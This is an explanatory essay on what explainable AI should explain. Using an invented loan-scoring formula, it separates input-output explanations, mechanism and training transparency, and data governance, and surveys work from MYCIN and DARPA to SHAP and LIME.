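# What Explainable AI Should Explain: Outputs, Mechanisms, Training and Data Governance

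## What do people want to know when they ask for AI to be explained?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on making AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or live with their decisions. People want different things from an explanation. Someone whose loan application a bank rejects wants to know why. An engineer wants to find a fault, and a regulator may want to know where the data came from and who checked them. An explanation can fully meet one of these needs without helping with the others.

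A small invented example helps to keep the wishes apart. Suppose a lender scores each applicant with the formula

score = 40 + 30I − 20D − 10ID

Here I is 1 if the applicant's income is sufficient and 0 if it is not, and D is 1 if the applicant's credit file shows a default (a debt that went unpaid) and 0 if it shows none. The lender approves scores of 50 or more. That allows four kinds of applicant:

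| Income sufficient (I) | Default on file (D) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 40 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | refuse |

The last term of the formula, −10ID, matters only when I and D are both 1. A default therefore lowers the score by 20 points for someone with insufficient income and by 30 for someone with sufficient income. The applicant in the second row, for example, has sufficient income and a default on file, scores 40 and is refused.

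### Models, parameters and training

The formula is a model, a mathematical function that turns an input (the values of I and D) into an output (the score). Its parameters are the four numbers 40, 30, −20 and −10. Somebody at the lender chose the 50-point line, which is part of the wider system but not of the model. The system consists of the model and the software, people and procedures around it.

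An analyst could have picked the four parameters by hand. In machine learning, an algorithm finds them from training data, which in this case would be records of past borrowers with a note of how each loan turned out. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the usual procedure. Researchers fix the general form of the function and choose a loss function, which measures how far a prediction lies from the known answer. One common choice is the squared difference. The algorithm then starts from some initial parameters $w$ and changes them step by step, so as to bring down the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

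$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y^{(i)}-f_w(x^{(i)})\right)^2$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the data on the $i$-th past borrower, $y^{(i)}$ is the known outcome and $f_w$ is the model with parameters $w$. Finally the researchers test the model on examples that they kept out of training, and if it does well they usually put it to use. At no point does anyone have to write down a reason why a parameter has the value it has.

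This hardly matters with four parameters, but most of the systems that people now call AI are neural networks, which consist of many simple units called neurons, connected in layers. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a separate parameter (a "weight"), adds up the results, and passes the sum through a threshold-like function to the next layer. The general-purpose models that produce text and images or carry out tasks on a computer are very large neural networks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

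The developer of such a model has all its parameters in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can replay every multiplication that led to a given output. This record is complete, but it doesn't explain the output in terms a person can reason with. For the loan formula, the table above does, and it covers every possible case. With twenty yes-or-no features instead of two, the same table would need more than a million rows. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even people with all the relevant training may understand in principle how a network functions and still find it infeasible to go through its weights and connections. Individual parts can also be hard to describe simply. For example, researchers found a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

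Researchers disagree about how far this ignorance still extends. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the publication page of the company's interpretability team, states that nobody really knows how large language models work internally. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. But understanding most neurons one at a time is not enough to understand what they do together. The Anthropic team long pursued that fuller account, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that it has since turned towards work of more immediate use to safety.

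How a network learned is a separate question. Stein and Raidl point out that a network's designers may not understand this, even though they run the training and have full access to it. Stein and Raidl call this "learning opacity" and distinguish it from "prediction opacity", which is ignorance of the real-world patterns that the finished model encodes.

### Burrell's three sources of opacity

An AI system can be opaque even when nobody is hiding anything. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, and her classification has become the standard one. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is technical illiteracy, since reading and writing code is a specialist skill that most people lack. The third comes from learned models themselves, at the scale people use them. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018)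 describes this third source as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale.

Disclosure alone solves only the problem of secrecy, as when the lender keeps its formula confidential. It does not overcome technical illiteracy, because an applicant who has never met an interaction term will not learn much from "−10ID". That applicant needs a translation, or an adviser who can read the formula. If the lender replaces the formula with a large neural network and publishes every weight, specialists can run the network but still cannot follow how it produces its outputs.

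Ending secrecy is not always easy, either, and *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* notes that in some cases it might not even be desired. A lender, for example, would probably defend secrecy by pointing to applicants who learn to game the score. The paper also argues that designers can address both illiteracy and scale by building explanation facilities into the system. That seems right for illiteracy, but it helps less with scale, because an explanation short enough to read does not make the model any smaller. The reader gets a simpler substitute for the model and has to trust that the two match.

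Burrell's underlying idea was that different kinds of opacity need different remedies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends this idea from algorithms to the institutions that oversee them. One of its cases is the US Food and Drug Administration, which has more than 1,250 devices to deal with. That is more than the agency can review, and more disclosure would add to its workload.

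### Four questions about one refusal

Go back to the applicant who scored 40. The applicant, or an auditor acting for the public, could ask the lender four different things.

1. Why did this application get this result? An answer relates the features of the input to the output. For instance, the default on file made the difference, since the same applicant without it would have scored 70. This is an input-output explanation, and it need not describe the inside of the model.
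2. How does the model compute a score? Here the answer is the formula itself, including the less obvious fact that a default costs more to people with sufficient income. Being able to inspect and understand that computation is mechanism transparency.
3. How did training produce that rule? The extra 10 points might reflect thousands of past loans or a dozen odd ones. Training transparency is the possibility of finding out.
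4. Is the default record right, and who answers for it? This is a question about data governance: the rules, decisions and records by which people collect, check, use and keep data.

The answers are surprisingly independent of one another. Suppose the default belongs to a stranger with the same name. Then D should have been 0, the score should have been 70, and the lender should have approved the loan. Yet the lender could have answered the first three questions truthfully and in full. The default on file did decide the case, the formula is the real one, and training on accurate records of other people did produce it. The refusal is still a mistake, but only somebody who checks the file will find it.

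Conversely, a lender may have perfect records, with a named person responsible for each, but run a model that no one on its staff can understand. The output doesn't show the reason for it either. The applicant in the third row of the table had no default but also received a score of 40 and a refusal.

Different people tend to ask different questions from this list first. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): An Engineering Perspective* (2021) groups questions by who asks them. Engineers and scientists want to know the system's overall logic, how it learned and from which data. End users want to know the logic behind decisions and how their own data are protected and used. The paper lists the question of whether a person has a right to challenge the decision under ethicists, although the person whom the lender refused presumably has the most reason to ask it.

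### From MYCIN to DARPA

People wanted AI to explain itself long before today's neural networks. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections and their treatment. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that the team obtained from experts, each with a number for the strength of the conclusion. One rule was that if an organism is gram-negative and has the shape of a coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

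The program's explanation feature began as a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the project's own history, says that Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, added a command that displayed the rule the program was considering, in LISP code. The team then realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Randall Davis turned the command into WHY, added a second command, HOW, and had the program keep a tree of its goals and the rules it had tried for each.

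*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, demonstrates the WHY and HOW commands. The program prompts the physician to enter whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the screen shows the rule that uses this fact to determine the organism's category. A second WHY moves one level up, to the rule that uses the category to identify the organism. HOW moves down the tree and shows the grounds for something already established. When the physician applies it to the gram stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question where the physician entered the result.

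For a program like this, "why this result" and "how the model computes it" have the same answer, because the rules it displays are the rules it used. The trace doesn't answer the other two questions. It goes back only as far as what the user typed, right or wrong. It also leaves out the reasons for the rules, a gap that Clancey discovered when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's knowledge, as he describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One rule forbade tetracycline for children under eight, but MYCIN didn't contain the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey also found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct.

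A neural network can't give even the kind of explanation that MYCIN gave well, because it has no list of if-then rules to print. In August 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) presented prospective bidders with a research programme on the problem called Explainable Artificial Intelligence, a name the whole field later adopted. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides by the programme's manager, Gunning (2016), lists what a user wants to know: why the system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. The slides show training data and the learning process as boxes that come before the user, but none of the questions is about where the data came from.

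DARPA's explainable AI programme was meant for end users who depend on a system's decisions, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which machine recommendations to pursue. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) reports that the agency deliberately chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" to signal its interest in the psychology of explanation. The four-year programme, which began in May 2017, accordingly planned to judge explanations by experiments on people, testing whether users found them clear, could predict what the system would do next, and performed their task better with them. It funded work on models with a more readable structure, but also on "model induction", which infers a simpler, approximate model by experimenting on a finished one from outside. DARPA therefore accepted some explanations that did not reveal the model's internal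 mechanism.

### What explanation is for

The MYCIN team eventually listed five reasons for wanting a system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Current lists are different. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers pursue incompatible goals under one name, with some projects serving end users who seek trust, others developers who need to debug, and others regulators who require accountability. Five goals recur often enough that they need to be treated separately.

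DARPA's programme put trust first, saying that users should "appropriately trust" a system, which includes distrusting it where it is weak. Acceptance and persuasion, from the older list, are different from trust. The 200 physicians surveyed by the MYCIN researchers ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program, so developers have a commercial reason to supply them. But an explanation that leads the refused applicant to accept a decision based on a stranger's default has persuaded them of something false.

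People who want to contest a decision need less understanding of the model and more facts about their own case. The applicant does not need the formula if the lender discloses that a default was on file and where the entry came from. An engineer debugging the model, who suspects that the extra 10-point penalty is based on a handful of unusual borrowers, needs the parameters and the training data and has little use for an explanation of any single refusal.

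Accountability concerns people. The MYCIN chapter argued that physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on advice and therefore have to understand the grounds for it. At the lender, studying the model will not reveal who set the cutoff at 50 or who decided to rely on that credit file.

The remaining goal is scientific insight. A model that predicts well may have picked up a pattern that nobody had noticed, and an economist might want to know whether a default really is more informative about people with good incomes. The −10 in the formula would not settle this, because the penalty could just as well be a by-product of whom the lender chose to lend to in the past. Afroogh and colleagues note that "explanation" in this field generally means understanding how a model works rather than how the world works.

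## How does explaining an output differ from making a system transparent?

An explanation is a statement about a decision, whereas transparency means that people can look at something for themselves and understand what they find. The lender in the loan example could explain its refusal in one sentence ("there is a default on your file") without letting anybody see the formula, the code or the file, but the applicant would have to take the lender's word for it. The lender could also publish all of its code without explaining any refusal, which would not help an applicant who cannot read code.

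Most writers on the subject accept some distinction of this kind, but they draw it differently and sometimes use the same word for opposite sides. Mittelstadt warns in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the field has no broadly agreed definitions of its main terms.

### The model and the work around it

Mittelstadt distinguishes interpretability, transparency and traceability by the question a person asks. Interpretability concerns how a model functions and how it produced a given output. Transparency concerns how people and institutions designed, tested and governed the system. Traceability concerns the evidence an investigator would later need. In the loan case, interpretability covers the formula and the fact that the default changed the outcome. Transparency covers who set the threshold at 50 and whether anyone tested the formula before using it. Traceability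 depends on whether the lender stored the value D = 1, its source and the version of the formula used. A lender that overwrites its files every month cannot reconstruct an old refusal, even if its formula is simple.

Within interpretability, Mittelstadt distinguishes a model's functionality (its internal calculation) from its behaviour (its outputs). "The default decided your case" explains behaviour, and it is true even though it doesn't mention the term −10ID. Explaining functionality would require including that term.

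Many methods build a simpler model that imitates the original, and researchers then call the imitation an explanation. Mittelstadt objects that it is only a tool for arriving at explanatory statements. For the loan formula, if the four kinds of applicant count equally, the best-fitting approximation without an interaction term is 42.5 + 25I − 25D. It misses each score by only 2.5 points and gets all four decisions right. But it implies that a default lowers everyone's score by 25 points, when the real reduction is 20 for people with insufficient income and 30 for the rest. Its faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the model computes, is therefore perfect for the decisions but poor for the rule that produces them.

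*A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms* (Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues, 2021) uses "transparency" for both sides of Mittelstadt's distinction. Behaviour-based transparency gives insight into how a model makes decisions, while process-based transparency covers the whole pipeline, including the intended use, the origin of the data and the team responsible. Explainability then means translating either kind into something a particular person can understand. For example, an engineer can use the loan formula as it stands, but the applicant needs it translated.

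A document about how people built a model can therefore serve as an explanation. Lucic and colleagues suggest that an executive deciding whether to deploy a model widely might learn more from a model card, a short standard document about the model, than from feature scores for five particular inputs. This is plausible, but they were describing a planned study and had no results to support it.

A third distinction is whether an explanation covers the model's origins. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) call an explanation an "attribute" explanation if it covers only how the model used its input features. A "model" explanation also covers how the model arose from training data and background knowledge. In one of their examples, a service robot takes the long way round a building and, when asked why, replies that Fred told it to go that way last week.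 At the lender, "the default counted against you" is an attribute explanation. For a model explanation, the lender would have to point to the past borrowers whose records produced the extra 10-point penalty. Sheh and Monteath want model explanations because they can suggest where else a system will make the same mistake.

Sheh and Monteath add two more dimensions. The first is whether an explanation justifies a particular decision or describes something more general, such as where the decision boundary lies. The second is the explanation's source. An "introspective" explanation comes from the process that made the decision, while a "post-hoc rationalisation" comes from another module or from an observer who sees only the decisions. Users may be unable to tell which kind they have. The imitation formula above, for instance, looks as authoritative as the real one. Sheh and Monteath accept a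 merely plausible account from a service robot, but not in a forensic investigation.

### Divisions inside the machine

"Understanding the model" can also mean several things. Mittelstadt reports that the computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished three targets: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. A model is simulatable if one person can grasp all of it, as with the loan formula. A similar formula with 500 features would be decomposable, since each parameter would still have its own meaning, but nobody could hold all of it in mind. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training algorithm, which an analyst may understand without knowing why it produced −10.

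Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and technical illiteracy and considers only the opacity that troubles experts. Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that a program carries out. At the lender, this is the scoring formula.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out.
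- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

A system can be transparent in one of these ways but not in another. Suppose a programmer at the lender stopped the software from crashing by making it treat a missing credit file as a default. The formula on paper would no longer describe what the program does. Creel discusses such patches, known as kludges, in climate models, where they accumulate as scientists join many sub-models, and argues that they can change the algorithm itself. Run transparency would show that the program received D = 1 for this applicant, but not that the default belonged to a stranger.

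Creel also notes that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. "Functional transparency" covers both, and Creel encourages people who use the term to divide it further.

A different approach is to start from who needs to know. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adapts the levels of analysis that David Marr devised for cognitive science and matches them to roles in a loan-assessment system. Applied to the formula here, the result looks like this:

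| Question | What answers it | Who mostly asks | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | The mapping from inputs to outputs | Staff who enter the data | I = 1 and D = 1 give 40 |
| Why does it do that? | The features of the world that the inputs and outputs stand for | Applicants, staff who act on the score, examiners | Past borrowers with defaults repaid less often |
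| How does it do it? | The steps in between | Developers | 40 + 30 − 20 − 10 |
| Where does it happen? | The physical components | Hardware engineers, sometimes regulators | A server, and the country it stands in |

Zednik's less obvious claim is that answering the "why" question requires looking at the world rather than inside the machine. He illustrates it with a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that seemed to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy tanks but had learned to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones. The stranger's default is also a failure of the connection between system and world, because D should stand for a fact about this applicant but stands for a fact about somebody else.

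Zednik is less convincing on what applicants may know. He defends giving them the "why" but not the "how" because the data structures and processes are the provider's property. But ownership doesn't settle what a person needs to know in order to object. An applicant who wants to argue that the lender punishes defaults too harshly among people with good incomes needs to know about the −10.

### Six explanations for one applicant

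In guidance from 2020, the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute, distinguished six types of explanation. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, a page of course material, describes what goes into each. For the refused applicant they might contain the following:

| Type | Possible content |
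|---|---|
| Rationale | The default decided the case |
| Responsibility | Who manages the scoring, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | Which credit file the lender used, and where it came from |
| Fairness | Whether similar applicants from other groups received the same decision |
| Safety and performance | How often the formula gets it wrong |
| Impact | How the lender considered the effects of a refusal on people |

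Most of these have a process-based part, about how people built and ran the system, and an outcome-based part, about the individual decision. In a data explanation, for example, the process-based part covers who chose the training data and how they checked its quality, while the outcome-based part identifies the data used for this applicant. Only the outcome-based part is likely to expose the stranger's default, and only if the applicant reads it and sees that the entry is wrong.

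This list is more useful to an applicant than a division into model and process, because it includes a person to contact. But it uses the word "explanation" loosely. Several of the six types call for an organisation to show that it acted properly, which is a justification. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives the reason a decision is good and need not describe how the decision was made. For example, a lender could give a very good justification for refusing people with defaults without disclosing anything about its formula.

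### One word with opposite meanings

"Transparency" has several incompatible senses. A lender that publishes only its formula is transparent in Lipton's sense but not in Mittelstadt's. If it instead publishes its test results, its data sources and the names of the staff responsible, but uses a neural network that nobody can follow, it is transparent in Mittelstadt's sense but not in Lipton's. The Alan Turing Institute would ask for both a model that people can follow and published information about how it was built and tested. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) points out that in research on human-computer interaction, a "transparent" program is more likely to be one that the user doesn't notice at all.

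Policy documents rely so heavily on the word "transparency" that confusion about its meaning has practical effects. Two organisations could sign the same guideline with quite different obligations in mind. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, cite a finding that transparency was the most common principle across 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. They also describe a report on "algorithmic transparency" that listed seven matters to address. Only one was specifically about algorithms, and the others included data, goals, compliance and usage.

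Other terms cause similar confusion. For Sheh and Monteath, a "model explanation" covers the model's origins in training. Mittelstadt, following a classification by Guidotti and colleagues, uses the same phrase for a simple approximation of the whole model, which does not cover its training. Gyevnar and colleagues call a simple linear formula interpretable, but explainable only if some method communicates its reasoning to people who cannot read the parameters.

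Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that some writers treat transparency as a property of AI systems, while others treat it as a matter of what people are in a position to know. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question the assumption that seeing a system amounts to knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

The safest remedy is to say each time what can be inspected, either the computation inside the model (mechanism transparency) or the learning process that produced the model (training transparency). Mechanism transparency includes simulatability, decomposability and, where it concerns the learned algorithm, Creel's functional transparency. Data governance is not strictly a form of transparency, because a lender can govern its data well without disclosing the records to anyone.

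An input-output explanation requires none of these. It can be post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces it for an existing model. It can also come straight from an interpretable model, one simple enough in form for a person to follow its computation directly.

### The transparency gap

Gyevnar and colleagues trace part of the confusion to a difference of purpose, which they call the "transparency gap". They compared XAI with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, and with the AI Act, mainly as drafted by the European Commission in April 2021. They argue that in law transparency is a means to ends such as accountability and the protection of rights, while in XAI it is seen as a property of an algorithm and an end in itself.

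The difference becomes clear when a system makes a mistake. Gyevnar and colleagues call a system trustworthy if it gives users good reasons to accept an output as correct, and accountable if it lets people assign blame when the output is incorrect. An explanation such as "the default decided your case" may accurately describe how the formula worked but give the applicant no way to challenge the entry. They also cite a warning from the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that a right to explanation could end up permitting poor automated decisions, as long as each comes with some explanation.

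DARPA wanted users to know when to trust a system and how to correct its errors, and the MYCIN team had five purposes in mind, so the charge that XAI pursues transparency for its own sake is too strong. The gap is easier to see in what researchers examine, which is usually a model apart from the organisation that uses it.

The charge that XAI has neglected data is stronger. The draft Act had detailed requirements for training, validation and testing data, and Gyevnar and colleagues found little in XAI that would help to meet them. They suggest automated "data explanation", in which researchers deliberately bias or distort a dataset, or add irrelevant examples, and observe the effect on the system. They also recommend datasheets, which record why and how a dataset was created. At the lender, distorting the loan records could show how much the 10-point penalty depends on a few unusual borrowers,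 while a datasheet could show who recorded the loans and which applicants are missing because the lender turned them away.

Gyevnar and colleagues want regulators to assess an explanation tool together with the system it explains, partly because an incorrect explanation is arguably more damaging than none. They don't want computer scientists to take over the legal question. A scientific cause is not always a legal one, and they think some misunderstanding between computer science and law is inevitable.

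### Is it all one causal question?

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, takes the opposite view from everyone who multiplies categories. He sorts the demands on XAI into six questions. Two concern the data: what explains their distribution, and what factors generate them. Two concern the model: how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal mechanisms function. The last two concern decisions: why the model made this one, and why it would have made another if the input had been different. Karimi argues that all six are questions about causes and that a structural causal model would answer them. Such a model has four parts:

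$$\mathcal{M}=\langle U,V,F,P(U)\rangle$$

$V$ is the set of variables the model explains, and $U$ is the set of background variables it takes as given. $F$ contains an equation for each variable in $V$ that determines its value from its causes, and $P(U)$ is the probability distribution over the background variables.

In this scheme, the loan formula is the equation for the score. To find what the score would have been without the default, one infers the background facts from the actual case, sets D to 0 and recalculates, which gives 70. Karimi proves that, under standard assumptions such as no unmeasured common causes, the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions accurately and completely. Karimi also proves that it is necessary, because any model that differs from it in an equation or in $P(U)$ will get at least one of the six wrong.

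Karimi, however, states the sufficiency theorem for the true causal model of the process that generated the data. At the lender, that process includes how people come to earn, borrow and default. Perfect knowledge of it would not reveal the lender's formula, because a second lender could train a model that allows no interaction on the same records and arrive at 40 + 30I − 20D. With the world and the applicant unchanged, the second lender would give our applicant 50 points and approve the loan that the first refused.

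Karimi assigns questions about a model's internals to a separate causal model of the trained network. Someone with causal models of both the world and the network could answer questions about either. But the two kinds of question would still be separate, because neither causal model can be derived from the other.

The necessity theorem proves less than it seems to. Karimi explicitly assumes that any two different causal models of the relevant kind disagree on at least one of the six questions, and the theorem follows almost immediately from that assumption. It also applies only to the six questions taken together. An applicant who wants only one answer can resubmit the form with D = 0 and see the score rise to 70, without any theory of why people default.

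Karimi presents the true causal model as an ideal that researchers rarely have but can try to approximate, much like the best theoretically possible classifier in statistics. This defence is reasonable, and the ideal is useful because using it requires people to specify what they imagine changing and in which system. Karimi also concedes that explanations based on correlation may be enough for detecting patterns or biases.

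Causal models can also cover part of data governance. One could include the software that attached the stranger's default to the applicant because the names matched. But it wouldn't specify who ought to have checked the match, or whether the lender was entitled to use the file. Karimi acknowledges a related objection, that it is hard to express questions like "What if a reasonable person had acted differently?" in such models. A court might well want to ask that question about the lender.

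### Transparent to whom?

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, start from the people who ask. They define transparency as a relation between a system and a role, such as a job candidate, a recruiter or an auditor. A role has three parts:

$$R=\langle Q_R,S_R,V_R\rangle$$

$Q_R$ is the set of questions that people in the role legitimately need answered, given their rights and duties. $S_R$ is what they know about how the process works, and $V_R$ is what they can observe as it runs, for example in logs. Brännström and colleagues compare $S_R$ to a manual in a drawer and $V_R$ to a wall of live gauges. The system is transparent to the role if $S_R$ is enough to answer every question in $Q_R$ about the structure of the process and $V_R$ is enough to answer every question about particular cases. An applicant who has the lender's formula but cannot see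 the credit file has $S_R$ but lacks the $V_R$ needed to answer questions about their own case.

They applied the idea to a municipality that was assessing an AI recruitment tool before introducing it. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. Software scores most candidates and outsourced human evaluators score the rest, but the recruiter's screen did not show who had scored each candidate. This mattered because the human evaluators took a candidate's earlier answers into account, while the software scored each answer separately.

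Brännström and colleagues then compared three ways of using the same tool. If it only takes in applications and filters out people who lack the basic requirements, recruiters can still say whether a given candidate meets the criteria. If its ranking replaces the recruiters' own first scoring, they can only partly answer that question. If a cutoff on the ranking automatically removes lower-ranked candidates, recruiters cannot answer it for those candidates, because no human assessor has looked at them. The tool is identical in all three scenarios, so inspecting the tool alone would not reveal the difference.

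The older human process was not especially open either. Staff made decisions in informal meetings and kept little more than personal notes, so an appeals assessor could not tell from the records whether anyone had followed the official procedure. Once the AI ranking was in place, an assessor could partly check this. As a result of the assessment, the municipality began logging informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates human evaluators had scored.

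This is a single case, and Brännström and colleagues judged answerability themselves. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm that carried out the assessment. The case still supports the definition, because the assessment led to repairs that studying the scoring software alone would probably not have suggested. The definition doesn't determine which questions are legitimate, and it deliberately ignores whether people can understand the answers. A full printout of a neural network's weights might therefore formally settle a question but be useless to anyone who reads it.

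In the recruitment case, candidates know what they said in the interview and an appeals assessor knows how the scoring works, but neither has the other's information. Similarly, the loan applicant knows that they never defaulted but not that the lender's file records a default, while the lender knows about the recorded default but has no reason to doubt it.

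## How can an output be explained from its inputs alone?

An outsider can learn a good deal about the lender's formula without seeing it. Suppose an auditor is allowed to submit invented applications to the scoring model and read the scores, but not to see the parameters, code or training records. This is called query access, and several widely used explanation methods need nothing more. They change the input, record the effect on the output, and use the results to explain one decision.

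The best-known methods for explaining an output from its inputs alone are Shapley values, local surrogate models and counterfactual explanations. They produce different numbers for the applicant who scored 40 with sufficient income and a default on file, and all of those numbers are correct.

### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to build an explanation method called SHAP, which treats input features as the members and the model's output as the winnings. SHAP produces a feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its share of the difference between two outputs.

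The calculation needs a reference, some other input to compare with. Take an applicant with insufficient income and no default (I = 0, D = 0), who also scores 40. Now turn this reference applicant into ours by switching one feature at a time. There are two ways to do it:

- Income first: the score rises from 40 to 70, a change of +30. Adding the default then brings it back to 40, a change of −30.
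- Default first: the score falls from 40 to 20, a change of −20. Adding sufficient income then brings it back to 40, a change of +20.

An input's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over the possible orders. Income gets (30 + 20)/2 = +25 and the default gets (−30 − 20)/2 = −25. These values add up to zero, the difference between the two scores.

For any number of features, the formula is

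$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out feature $i$. The value $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The square bracket is the change in output from switching feature $i$ to the applicant's value after the features in $S$ have switched. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the features in $S$, and no others, come before feature $i$.

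Lundberg and Lee justify averaging over orders with a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that add up one number per feature, only the Shapley values have three properties together: the numbers account for the whole output, a feature that is absent from the input gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. This is a good argument for dividing the difference this way, but the theorem applies only after somebody has chosen $v$, which determines what the applicant is compared with.

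The values depend heavily on that decision. If the reference is an applicant with sufficient income and no default, who scores 70, our applicant's income gets 0, because both incomes are sufficient, and the default gets −30. Software often uses a whole population as the reference instead. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 42.5, and the values are +11.25 for income and −13.75 for the default. Sarpong and Commey (2026) reviewed 105 works on such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that no feature attribution is free of assumptions of this sort.

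Calculating the values exactly also requires an output for every group of features. Each added feature doubles the number of groups, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

### Local surrogate models

Researchers call an imitation like 42.5 + 25I − 25D, from the previous section, a surrogate. That one covers the whole loan formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a surrogate only to the model's behaviour close to one input, on the grounds that a complicated model may still be fairly simple in a small neighbourhood. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), works as follows:

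1. Make many variants of the input, for example by removing words from a text or greying out patches of an image.
2. Query the model on each variant.
3. Give each result a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted results, usually a linear formula with only a few features.

In symbols, the explanation of input $x$ is

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

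where $f$ is the original model, $g$ is a candidate surrogate from a family $G$ of simple models, and $z$ is a variant of the input. $z'$ is the same variant in a form that people can read, such as a list of the words it contains. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks with distance from $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity.

The refused applicant has sufficient income and a default, and scores 40. Two neighbours each differ from the applicant in one feature. The one with insufficient income scores 20, and the one without a default scores 70. The only linear formula that fits all three scores is 50 + 20I − 30D, where I is 1 for sufficient income and D is 1 for a default, and both are otherwise 0. The explanation is therefore +20 for income and −30 for the default.

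This surrogate matches the lender's formula exactly for the three applicants used to fit it. For the remaining applicant, who has insufficient income and no default, it gives 50 points and an approval, while the formula gives 40 and a refusal. Including that applicant in the fit changes the coefficients, and therefore the explanation. They become about +23.3 and −26.7 if each changed feature halves an applicant's weight, or +25 and −25 if all applicants are weighted equally. Someone has to choose how quickly the weights shrink, and that choice can't be derived from the loan formula.

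Lundberg and Lee showed that this kind of regression can also produce Shapley values with the right weights. The surrogate must match the applicant and the reference exactly, and each mixture in between gets a weight that depends on how many features it takes from each. With two features, the two mixtures are weighted equally. The applicant and the reference (I = 0, D = 0) both score 40, so the two coefficients must sum to zero. One mixture scores 30 points above the reference and the other scores 20 below, so the best-fitting coefficients are +25 and −25. SHAP and LIME are therefore more similar than they look, and much of the difference between them is in the weights.

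LIME's early success was in finding bugs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it got 94% of unseen examples right. But LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An engineer can see from such an explanation that the classifier relies on irrelevant words, even if the coefficients are inaccurate.

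Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged two ways the method can fail. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of image patches will explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. A model may also be strongly non-linear even close to the input, in which case the surrogate may fit it poorly. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled variants and showing the user that figure. This seems the least that anyone giving such an explanation to an applicant should do.

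### Counterfactual explanations

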